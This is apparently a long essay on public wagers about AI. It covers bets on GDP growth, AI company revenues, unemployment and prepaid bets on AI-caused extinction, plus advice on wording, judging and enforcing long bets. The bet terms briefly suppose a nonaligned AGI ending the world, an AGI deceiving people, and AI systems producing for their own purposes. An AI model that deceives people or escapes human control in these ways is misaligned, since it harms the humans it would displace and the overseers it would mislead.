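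- automation spreads quickly through the whole economy
- people keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates
- there are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value
- AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively

If these five were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 72% for their joint probability to reach the bet's 20%. They are probably not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would also speed up automation elsewhere.

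The condition about spending is the most interesting because AI could fail to meet it by being too successful. When a product becomes cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* notes that this happened to agriculture and manufacturing, and concludes that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Suppose AI-made goods take 20% of spending and grow by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. The economy grows by

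0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 2% = 11.6%

If the AI-made goods became so cheap that they accounted for only 10% of spending, growth would fall to 6.8%, even though their output kept growing just as fast.

Other economists also expect a delay. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarizes an article by Charles Jones, who says AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

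Moll's bet is much safer than his essay. Growth of 12% in 2032 would go badly against the essay and still win him $10,000.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. (Besiroglu was Barnett's partner in the losing bet on benchmarks.) They argued that AI workers would multiply much faster than people, that increasing workers and machines together would restore increasing returns, and that rapid automation would itself greatly increase output. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled out explosive growth.

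A simpler version of the argument assumes robots can make everything, including more robots. If a robot can build *A* robots a year and society puts a share *s* of output into building them, the number of robots grows at a rate of *s* × *A*. If each robot can build one robot a year and society reinvests 20% of output, the economy grows by 20% a year without new inventions. This contradicts the claim that explosive growth also requires research to take off, though it assumes complete automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about 1.1 years using existing production methods at their current rate of use.

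Complete automation by 2033 seems unlikely, so partial automation matters more for the bet. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. This result surprised Epoch's researchers and comes from the model's default settings, so it suggests that the fast-growth side could win but is weaker evidence that it will.

Anthropic's economists have published scenarios for 2030, not forecasts, that give a sense of how capable and widely used AI would have to be for growth to reach the bet's threshold. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that AI raises GDP by 1.6% in the "modest" scenario and 8.3% in the "substantial" one, in which AI can do half of all knowledge work. Only the "extreme" scenario, in which AI does nearly all knowledge work and firms adopt it very quickly, reaches growth of 15%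 a year. That figure is for total GDP, so even slight population growth would leave growth per head just short of the threshold.

These arguments are about what happens once AI can replace most workers. Because the bet closes in about seven years, much of the disagreement is about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how soon people will build the factories and robots.

### How GDP can miss a transformation

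Both sides of the bet accept GDP as the measure. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could transform life without raising GDP growth much, even if statisticians make no mistakes.

This is because they calculate growth by averaging the growth rates of all goods, weighted by the share of spending on each. In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. People have as much food as before and now have music too, but growth falls below 5%. As people get their fill of food, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and growth falls toward 1%.

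Trammell thinks something similar could happen if robots made every existing product almost free while also inventing many new ones that are still scarce. People would then spend most of their money on the scarce products, which would dominate the growth figures. He compares this to how readers spend their money on new books even though anyone can have unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*.

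He considers growth up to a million or more times today's rate a natural central case for a fully automated world, though he is extremely uncertain. He also gives about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently limits growth to at most ten times today's rate. Overall, his median forecast is that growth peaks at about ten times today's rate, or roughly 20% a year if growth is now about 2%. That is above the bet's threshold, but he thinks regulation and slow adoption could delay it for two or three decades.

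MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen could therefore lose even if AI changes daily life enormously by 2033. Since Moll also expects very capable AI, a win for him would be weak evidence about what AI can do. The bet is a good test of GDP forecasts, such as the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year.

### Caplan's bets on world output

Caplan has made two longer bets on growth. In July 2023 he bet Barnett that world output would not exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the stakes as his $2,000 against Barnett's $500, both measured in shares of the S&P 500 bought that month. Barnett's break-even probability is 20%, the same as MacAskill's.

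Caplan argues that politics will hold growth back because builders can wait ten years for permits. But he asks how world output could "more than double in a year", while the bet's terms require a rise of just over 30%. If he read 130% of the old peak as growth of 130%, he agreed to a much riskier bet than he thought. A worked example in the terms would have prevented such a misreading.

The terms followed a bet between Barnett and Ted Sanders, which also lets Barnett win if world energy use exceeds 130% of its previous peak. Measuring energy use avoids having to weight different goods, though AI could transform the economy without increasing energy use that much.

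In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet on world output with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The bet appears to date from 2024 or early 2025, because it uses 2024 as its baseline and covers "the next 20 years" to the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if output in any year is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is 1/6, or about 17%. He believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history.

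Steady growth of 7.2% a year would quadruple output in 20 years but never meet the 15% condition in Moll's bet. A single year of 15% growth would barely help Karnofsky, because his bet depends on the size of the total change rather than how suddenly it happens.

Caplan has also agreed to count production that official figures omit. Karnofsky's example is AI systems that build huge amounts in outer space for their own purposes, without selling any of it to people. This protects Karnofsky if the statistics become useless, but Caplan then has to estimate the missing output. He needs to find it only "plausible" that output crossed one of the limits, which gives Karnofsky some protection. If Caplan can't judge, his chosen substitutes will, starting with Alex Tabarrok. Counting the missing output doesn't solve Trammell's problem, since Caplan must still decide how to weigh new goods against old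 ones.

### A market crash by the end of 2026

Bets can also be settled by figures from company accounts. In the first half of 2025, Remmelt Ellen bet $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

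Revenues have moved far in the other direction. OpenAI's annual revenue run rate has passed $40 billion, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026). That is more than $3 billion a month, about twice OpenAI's threshold for the full year. Anthropic's run rate has passed $65 billion, according to a source cited in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026). That is over $5 billion a month, more than 13 times Anthropic's threshold for the year. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July, according to *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026). Even if Nvidia's sales collapsed this autumn, Ellen would still need one of the other two conditions to be met, so Abramovitch is almost certain to win.

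The revenue terms never fitted Ellen's forecast well, because he thought a crash would most plausibly come from investors withdrawing their money while customers kept paying for subscriptions. He had suggested measures of venture-capital deals, but Abramovitch objected that interest rates or tariffs could move those for reasons unrelated to AI. Ellen accepted revenue as a compromise in return for good odds. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 25% and later to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250. He also regarded the bet as a hedge, because he wanted to use the winnings to organize resistance to weakened AI companies.

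### Unemployment in 2027

*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes another bet, which grew out of a conversation in the comments under Ellen and Abramovitch's announcement. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Under the terms agreed on 19 May 2025, Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause Manheim chooses if US unemployment, which was 4.0% in 2024, averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause Grilo chooses. Manheim breaks even in expectation if the chance of unemployment above that threshold is one third.

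Manheim took the bet partly because he expected faster AI progress than Grilo did and partly because he was pessimistic about US economic policy. He thought that AI companies would displace workers if they did well, and that the stock market would crash if they did badly. He could therefore win because AI succeeded or because it failed, and the unemployment rate alone would not show which had happened.

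Manheim said that the odds were close to fair by his own estimate and that he was betting mainly to put his views on record. A reader objected that people should make bets they expect to be very profitable, because others learn less from a bet at nearly fair odds. The reader has a point, although people could learn more about Manheim's estimate from his explanation than from the stakes.

The two men also found a gap in the terms after agreeing to them. Grilo thought the published rate should decide the bet even if it became unreliable, but Manheim worried that the government might stop collecting the data for political reasons, and suggested choosing an arbiter or calling off the bet. Grilo agreed to either option if they both thought the definition or reliability of the rate had changed significantly.

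## Betting on the end of the world

Grilo and Manheim should be able to settle their bet on unemployment in 2028. A bet on human extinction is harder to arrange, because anyone who correctly predicts extinction won't be alive to collect. On ordinary terms, a pessimist therefore can't profit and risks losing the stake, however confident they are.

A prepaid bet gets around this by having the side that expects survival pay first. Suppose Ada thinks AI may well wipe out humanity before 2030, and Ben thinks it won't. Ben gives Ada $100 today. If humanity is wiped out before 2030, she has had the use of his $100 and owes nothing. If humanity survives until then, she pays him $200.

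### The 2017 bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

In January 2017 Bryan Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation since then, unless "nonaligned" AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are "still running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would still owe the $200 after a catastrophe that killed 99% of people. He wins only if nobody is left on the surface and an AGI outside human control is using most of the space resources humanity could have had for things of little human value.

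Other clauses deal with the cause. Caplan wins if somebody who controls an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world, but not if somebody builds one and turns it loose. These clauses make no financial difference, since Caplan couldn't collect either way, and he said he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. Yudkowsky also specified that Caplan wins if everyone still seems to be walking around and no AGI is known to have done anything, even if someone argues that we live in a simulation or that an AGI is deceiving us.

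In a comment under Caplan's original post (2017), Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky joked that he made the bet to exploit Caplan's winning streak by having him bet on the world's survival. He warned that the bet did not necessarily mean he had a strong view about the odds.

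### The break-even probability of catastrophe

Suppose Ben pays Ada $1 now, and she owes him *R* dollars after *T* years, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Let *r* be the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. At that rate a dollar due in *T* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*T* dollars today. If Ada puts the probability of catastrophe at *p*, she expects to repay with probability 1 − *p*, so

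expected gain = 1 − (1 − *p*) × *R* / (1 + *r*)^*T*

This comes to zero when

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / *R*

With no interest, this is the ordinary break-even probability, (*R* − 1)/*R*, because Ada in effect stakes *R* − 1 dollars against Ben's $1.

Yudkowsky's bet has a repayment multiple of 2 and runs for about 13 years. At a real interest rate of 2%, his break-even probability is

1 − 1.02¹³ / 2 ≈ 35%

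The result is 50% at an interest rate of 0%, about 17% at 4%, and zero at 5.5%, because money invested at 5.5% doubles in 13 years. Caplan earns 5.5% a year after inflation if the world survives and Yudkowsky pays, so he described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought higher rates were very unlikely, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky's catastrophe.

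An earlier deal had much longer odds. A commenter under Caplan's post wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000 plus inflation if someone created a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survived it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of that is 1%. He could have accepted those terms because he thought such an AI would almost certainly be fatal, or because he thought nobody would build one. The 2017 bet avoids this ambiguity but adds a deadline, so he can lose it by being wrong only about the date.

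### The same terms with less time to run

Caplan made his next bet of this kind nine years later. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), he reports paying $250 to "Greg Colburn", who will owe him $500 plus inflation if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

Caplan calls these the same terms, and the multiple and the deadline are indeed the same. But the new bet runs for less than four years. Taking 3.9 years and a 2% real interest rate, the break-even probability is

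1 − 1.02^3.9 / 2 ≈ 46%

If the world survives and he is repaid, Caplan earns about 19% a year. He argues that pessimists should like the bet better now because AI has advanced faster than most people expected. That is true only if their probability of catastrophe has risen enough. Someone whose estimate rose from 36% in 2017 to 45% in 2026 should have accepted the first bet but should refuse the second. Caplan would have had to ask for about $418 instead of $500 to keep the break-even probability at 35%.

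### Grilo's bet with Greg Colbourn

Vasco Grilo had already made a much larger prepaid bet in 2024. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes how he gave €10,000 to Colbourn's chosen recipient, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he must pay €20,000 in January 2028 to Grilo or an organization Grilo picks. The euro amount rises with US consumer prices.

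Colbourn signed that agreement as "Gregory Hamish Colbourn", so Caplan appears to have misspelled his name. Caplan doesn't mention the earlier bet, but the same Colbourn almost certainly made both. Colbourn said in 2024 that he had tried and failed to interest Caplan in a bet of this kind. He also said that he would rather bet against somebody who dismissed the danger than against people who partly agreed with him. Caplan fits that preference, since he writes that he scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI.

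| Bet | Paid first | Owed if the world survives, before inflation | Years | Real return if repaid | Break-even probability at *r* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% a year | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% a year | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.9 | 19% a year | 46% |

In the 2024 bet, Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million per year, while Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Still, Colbourn didn't think the 2027 deadline clearly favored him. He gave humanity roughly even odds of lasting more than five years, and he said he had made an exception on timing to get the bet done. His probability of doom by the end of 2027 was presumably a little under 50%, which is close to break-even.

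Colbourn made a third deal in March 2025, with a forum user who goes by bruce. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes it as a pair of gifts. In the first, bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. In return, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Colbourn's payments total only 1.5 times the original gift, but because part comes early, bruce's return is also about 20% a year.

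Colbourn owes bruce each payment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive. If a catastrophe killed 90% of people, he would owe bruce nothing, though he would still owe Grilo the €20,000 if he or an heir survived. The threshold makes little difference to someone who expects AI to kill everybody, but it could matter a great deal to someone more worried about a pandemic or a war.

### A loan under another name

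The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody expects to pay off a mortgage after the world ends either. He thought the bet was fine as a way for two well-known people to put their predictions on record, but just a loan without the public debate.

Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a loan would be better for Colbourn than his bet with Grilo. He thought Colbourn could borrow €10,000 elsewhere, give it to PauseAI, and repay about €15,000 after four years. If the world survived, the bet would cost him €20,000 plus inflation. Extinction would cancel either debt, so the loan is better whether Colbourn puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 99%.

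The break-even formula compares the bet only with doing nothing. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere has no financial reason to bet, so one who does bet either can't get such a loan or wants something besides money.

Colbourn said that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he would risk losing his collateral. This only partly answers the criticism, because even at 15% a year, the debt on a €10,000 loan would grow to about €16,700 over the term of the bet. His main reason for betting was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger, which a private loan would not have done.

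Another reader objected that when people accept bad terms for publicity, bets become less useful as evidence of what anyone believes. That seems right, since a bettor who gains attention worth €5,000 to his cause can accept terms that his probability of catastrophe would not justify.

### What the money is for

Stein-Perlman also argued that extra cash is useful to a pessimist only if he spends it before the world ends. Suppose Ada has $50,000 in savings and expects to have $40,000 left when the world ends. Ben's $100 then adds to the money she never spends. She gains from the bet only if she spends more before the deadline than she had planned, and the formula assumes that she does.

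Colbourn did have an immediate use for the money, since it went straight to PauseAI. He thought a donation in 2024 might help prevent a catastrophe, and that it was worth far more than twice as much money in 2028. But this makes his probability harder to infer. In the formula, (1 + *r*)^*T* is the number of later dollars that are as good to the bettor as one dollar now. If that number is 2 or more, the break-even probability of a bet that repays double is zero or less. By his own valuation, Colbourn should have accepted Grilo's terms whatever he thought of the odds of extinction by 2028. (He presumably valued early donations so highly because he thought the danger was near.)

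He also expected his investments to more than double over the period if the world survived. Anyone who expects that should be glad to borrow at Grilo's price, even if they aren't worried about AI.

### Default and small stakes

Prepaid bets expose one side to a risk that ordinary bets spread over both. Ben has already paid, so he has to trust Ada. If he thinks the world will almost certainly survive, he breaks even when the chance that she repays is

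(1 + *r*)^*T* / *R*

Grilo did this calculation with a 5% annual return, the long-run average on global shares after inflation. Over 3.67 years, the result was 1.20/2, so he needed to expect Colbourn to repay at least 60% of the debt on average. He expected about 90%.

The risk of default also affects what outsiders can infer about the pessimist, because a high rate of return on a prepaid bet can reflect doubts about the borrower as well as fears about AI. If Yudkowsky had privately thought he had only an 80% chance of repaying Caplan if the world survived, his break-even probability of catastrophe would have been about 19% instead of 35%.

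A reader of Caplan's post pointed out that a person who becomes more convinced of doom has less reason to keep money for repaying debts. Sasha, a commenter on Grilo's post, argued that if someone really expects the world to end within four years, it seems rational for him to spend everything and worry about his reputation in the unlikely event that he survives. Colbourn, who put the chance of doom at perhaps 60%, said he would not behave that way even at 90%, because people grabbing short-term gains at everyone else's expense had created the danger.

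Escrow, the usual protection against default, works badly here. If Ada locks up $200 to guarantee the repayment, she has less money to use before the deadline than if she hadn't bet. Colbourn offered his house as security, but had heard that such a contract would probably be unenforceable. Lenders mostly rely on the borrower's reputation, as bettors do in other bets that take years to settle.

The last objection is that the sums are trivial. One of Caplan's readers mocked the idea of proving sincerity about the most important question of the day with $100 over 13 years. That is a fair criticism of the 2017 bet, and the $250 in the 2026 bet isn't much better. Colbourn's €20,000 debt is harder to dismiss, and he said he would go up to $250,000. But larger stakes also make default more tempting, so a larger bet isn't necessarily stronger evidence.

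### Would sincere pessimists borrow heavily?

Caplan ends his 2026 post by saying he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years. He writes that doomers would obviously borrow this way if they took their view seriously.

Whether people who fear doom should borrow heavily depends on how likely they think it is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone over the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. That lowers the expected cost of a loan at 8% interest to roughly 7%, which gives them little reason to borrow heavily.

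Caplan's own terms would be a very bad deal for someone with that estimate. Even if the whole 10% fell before 2030, the expected repayment on his $250 would be 0.9 × $500 = $450. At 2% interest, that is worth about $417 today, so the pessimist would lose about $167 on average. Someone can therefore refuse the bet and still think AI is among the most dangerous things in the world, because a 10% chance of extinction is appalling but still far below the 46% needed to break even.

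The same reasoning applies to saving. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether someone who hears such forecasts should still invest in a pension. Most people should, because a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of needing the money.

Caplan has a better case against people who expect doom within a few years. Suppose someone gives doom a 50% chance by 2030 and can borrow $100,000 at 8% after inflation for 3.9 years. The loan looks cheap on average because he has an even chance of never repaying it, but he is just as likely to owe about $135,000 in 2030 with nothing left to pay it. A few good years may not be worth that risk, especially if he has a family. Spending somewhat more and saving somewhat less would be more sensible than taking on massive debt, and Caplan would be less likely to notice it.

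Colbourn comes fairly close to the kind of borrower Caplan has never met. He tried to borrow large sums on the chance that the world would end before he had to repay them, but banks turned him down. However, he wanted the money to campaign against that danger, and he planned to keep about half of his own money for the long term in case the world survived.

### What interest rates might show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that real interest rates should rise if enough people expect AI to cause a catastrophe or make them much richer, and act on that expectation. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save because they will need the money less later. In both cases, lenders become scarcer, which pushes rates up. Rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when they wrote,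 so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

The academic version, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, starts from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*

Here *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1%, *σ* at 1 and growth at 1%, the real interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A risk of extinction adds to *ρ*, so a 5% annual risk would raise the rate from 2% to about 7%.

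The formula for prepaid bets gives a similar answer. If everyone had believed in 2017 that the world had a 35% chance of ending by 2030, savers who would otherwise have lent at 2% would have wanted about 5.5%, the return Caplan is getting from Yudkowsky.

Chow and colleagues also looked for the link between growth and interest rates in data on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields show the real rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap, but they found the same relationship using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. None of this evidence comes from a period when growth approached 30%, so applying it to transformative AI requires some trust in the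 theory.

Critics have mostly attacked the part of the argument about growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues recognize a version of this problem. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, a richer person may still value an extra dollar highly and so may keep saving. The same could happen if people care mainly about how much they have compared with their neighbors. In either case, faster growth might leave interest rates unchanged, but a risk of extinction would still raise them.

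Uncertainty about who will benefit could even push interest rates down. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2% to 11%, while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his warning against treating long-term bond yields as a signal of what markets expect from AI. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the opposite effect. In that model, a household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and expecting this raises interest rates substantially beforehand. Because the effect on rates depends on the model's assumptions, low rates are weak evidence against fast growth.

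The theory is firmer for extinction, but it still requires people to act on their fears. Many may not, for the same reasons that Caplan's doomers don't borrow heavily. People who fear extinction may plan for survival because their plans won't matter otherwise, just as card players in a losing position often play as if the one card that could save them is coming.

Professional traders could in principle move interest rates by betting on what they expect from AI. A trader who expects AI to cause rapid growth can bet on rising rates and collect when the growth arrives, even if it surprises everyone else. A trader who expects extinction profits only if other people become frightened and push rates up while there is still time to spend the money, so he has little reason to correct a market that ignores the risk.

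## Writing, judging and enforcing a bet that runs for decades

A prepaid bet, like most long bets, depends on one side keeping a promise years later. Most long bets also need terms that still make sense at the deadline and someone to apply them. Bryan Caplan's bet on the European Union (EU) ran for almost twelve years and nearly failed because of its wording.

### Caplan's bet on the European Union

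In *America Alone*, the writer Mark Steyn cited an American intelligence forecast that the EU would collapse by 2020 and called the forecast rather cautious. In April 2008 Caplan offered Steyn and up to three others a $100 bet at even odds. According to Econlib (2008), Caplan would pay if any current EU member with more than 10 million people in 2007 "officially withdraws from the EU before January 1, 2020". Steyn and the economist David Henderson accepted.

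Steyn was much more likely to win on these terms than to be right about his own claim. Thirteen countries qualified, as Caplan notes in *My Complete Bet Inventory*, and Steyn would win if any one of them left. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaving by the deadline, he had a 49% chance of winning, even though the EU could easily survive the loss of one member.

A week before Britain's referendum of June 2016, Caplan wrote that a vote to leave would not be enough for him to lose. He promised to concede if the EU removed Britain from its list of members or the British government "officially announces a unilateral withdrawal", and he offered to accept an arbiter (Econlib, 2016). This clarification probably left him in a weaker position than the bet's original wording, "officially withdraws". When Britain gave the EU formal notice in March 2017 that it intended to leave, Steyn could have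 argued that the notice counted as announcing a unilateral withdrawal.

Steyn claimed victory after the referendum, and several friends advised Caplan to concede, but he refused. Britain was still a member on 1 January 2020 and left on 31 January, so Caplan won by about a month. He admitted in Econlib's *I Win My EU Bet* (2020) that he "clearly got lucky". Steyn paid, but wrote that he had assumed the bet was about "the disposition of the polity", meaning whether voters would turn against the EU (quoted in Caplan's *Steyn on Our EU Bet*).

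The original dispute was about whether the EU would collapse, and it had not, so one reader's description of the result as a draw in spirit seems too generous to Steyn. But if Britain had left five weeks earlier, Caplan would have lost the bet despite being right about the dispute.

Caplan relies on literal terms like these in his bets. Most of the ten bets in his early list were for $100 or less at even odds, and most depended on an official figure or a formal act. One used the "official initially reported" US unemployment rate, so later revisions could not change the result.

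The EU bet brought Caplan's record to 20 wins and no losses. A writer at Econlib compared this to calling 20 coin tosses in a row, at odds of more than a million to one. A reader of Caplan's announcement attributed the record to his habit of betting on the status quo, and said his opponents should demand better odds. Someone with a 95% chance of winning each bet would win 20 in a row 36% of the time, so much of Caplan's skill may lie in finding people who will accept even odds. Caplan wrote that he had spent far too much time over the previous two years worrying about his perfect record.

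### How terms go out of date

Caplan's terms gave a year for the population figures, which fixed the list of countries. Hungary had just over 10 million people in 2007 and fewer than 10 million a few years later, so without the year the bettors could have disagreed about whether it counted. Words for AI systems are likely to change faster than populations. A description such as "a machine that no person steers or advises during the test" should still be clear in 2050, when "autonomous agent" may mean something else.

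An event that neither side had in mind can also decide a bet. Henderson later bet Caplan that college enrollment would fall, because he expected people to avoid debt and earn credentials in other ways. He lost, but he writes in *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan* (Henderson, 2022) that if he had won, it would have been because campuses closed during the pandemic. Similarly, a war that destroyed chip factories could win bets for capability skeptics who had been wrong about the technology. Bettors can't list every such event, but they can state whether the cause of a result matters, which would have helped Martin Rees and Steven Pinker.

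Once an AI test is public, its questions and answers can enter models' training data, and a high score may then show only that a model has memorized them. The exam bet between Caplan and Matthew Barnett partly avoids this by using Caplan's six most recent midterms, a set that changes as he writes new ones, but the oldest could still be several years old. It would be safer for the adjudicator to write or choose the questions after the developer has finished the model. Giving people the same new test would show whether it had become easier or harder.

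Official figures change too. In early 2008 the climate scientist James Annan bet David Whitehouse, a skeptic of mainstream climate science, £100 that the world would set a new temperature record within four years. They agreed to use HadCRUT3, a British temperature series, according to Hunt (2012) in *How the BBC's More or Less confused the realities of climate change*. Skeptical Science reports that Annan had put his chance of winning at 87.5%. He lost because 1998 was still the hottest year in HadCRUT3, although two other major series already showed a newer record, as Annan (2012) points out in *Whitehouse bet*.

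Three months later, Britain's weather service replaced HadCRUT3 because it ran too cool, mainly for lack of Arctic data (dana1981, *First Look at HadCRUT4*, 2012). A commenter on Annan's post had already reported that 1998 was no longer the record year in the new version. If it had come out before the deadline, the two men would have had to decide which version counted.

Caplan had a similar worry about a bet on whether the US government would recover the money from its 2008 bank bailout. The bet depended on an official report due in 2013, and new laws had left him unsure what it would have to cover. The terms of a bet should therefore name a backup for each data source and specify whether the first published figure or a revised one decides the bet.

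### Who should decide

An official statistic is the least biased way to settle a bet, in that the agency producing it doesn't care who wins. It is also fairly quick. The growth bet of August 2026 should end within months of its deadline, since the US government expects to publish the final quarter's figure in early 2034. But the choice of statistic can favor one side, as the gaps in HadCRUT3 favored Whitehouse, and few statistics measure what AI can do.

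A neutral panel can judge things that no agency measures, such as whether a legal brief is persuasive, but it is slower. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage allow their panel to take months. If the bettors wait for a dispute before choosing judges, as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* allows, each can veto anyone who seems likely to rule against him. Naming the judges at the start prevents this, but some may die or lose interest over several decades. The terms therefore need a way to replace them, as the terms for the Turing committee do.

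An institution can outlive both bettors. The Long Now Foundation also reviews the terms before a bet begins, which may prevent more disputes than its rulings resolve. By 2017, Gwern had seen no complaints about its judgments, though few bets had finished. The foundation requires even odds and takes half of the investment growth, which is a high price for that service. An online record also may not last. The Long Now Foundation's *Long Bets Bet How Durable Are URLs* describes two speakers at a web conference who staked $500 each on whether the web address of their bet would survive.

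The moderators of a forecasting site have no stake in the bet and usually decide quickly, but they rule on the site's question, which may differ from the bettors' terms. Metaculus's collection on Caplan's bets has 24 questions and runs to the end of 2045. A bettor who relies on such a question risks the site closing before then or its moderators calling the result ambiguous.

The simplest arrangement, and the most obviously biased, is for one bettor to judge. In his bet with Holden Karnofsky on world output, Caplan decides whether he has won $1,000 or lost $5,000, and he named the people who would replace him as judge. This should work if the result is clear, because Caplan's reputation is worth more to him than the $6,000 difference. One reader joked that output might reach 3.99 times its 2024 level, just below Karnofsky's threshold of four times, which would be harder on both men.

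One trusted outsider with named successors is probably enough to judge most bets on AI capability. A panel makes sense when the stakes are large enough to pay for its time.

### What 27 years do to $1,000

The Kapor–Kurzweil bet runs for 27 years. At 3% annual inflation, $1,000 paid at the end of such a period buys only what

$1,000 / 1.03²⁷ ≈ $450

buys at the start. Inflation doesn't change the odds if both sides pay at the end, because it shrinks both stakes equally, but it gives each bettor less to lose. Indexing solves this by raising the payment in line with prices, to about $2,221 in this example. The growth bet names the exact consumer price index for the purpose, which avoids an argument about which one to use.

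Escrow has a different cost, which is that the bettors can't invest the money elsewhere. Suppose two people each have $1,000, shares return 7% a year, and inflation is 3%. Without a bet, each would end up with $2,797 in today's money. The table shows what each would have after an even bet, also in today's money, ignoring taxes and fees. With an unsecured promise, both keep their $1,000 in shares until the end.

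| Arrangement | Winner has | Loser has |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow, with no interest | $900 | $0 |
| Escrow that grows by 3% a year | $2,000 | $0 |
| Escrow invested in shares | $5,595 | $0 |
| Unsecured promise of $1,000, not indexed | $3,248 | $2,347 |
| Unsecured promise of $1,000, indexed | $3,797 | $1,797 |

If the stakes are held in escrow as cash, or in a form that only keeps up with inflation, even the winner ends up worse off than if she hadn't bet. Holding them in shares avoids this, but someone has to manage the account for 27 years. *Long Term Bets* suggests having a trusted friend invest both stakes and give everything to the winner's charity.

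Shares would probably be worth far more if AI had transformed the economy, so skeptics who lost an AI bet with stakes measured in shares would owe more than they had expected.

An indexed promise lets both people keep their money invested, but the loser may not pay. If a bettor stakes *a* against *b* and expects to collect her winnings with probability *d*, her break-even probability rises from *a*/(*a* + *b*) to

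*p* = *a* / (*a* + *d* × *b*)

At equal stakes, with a 50% chance of collecting, she needs to be 67% sure of winning.

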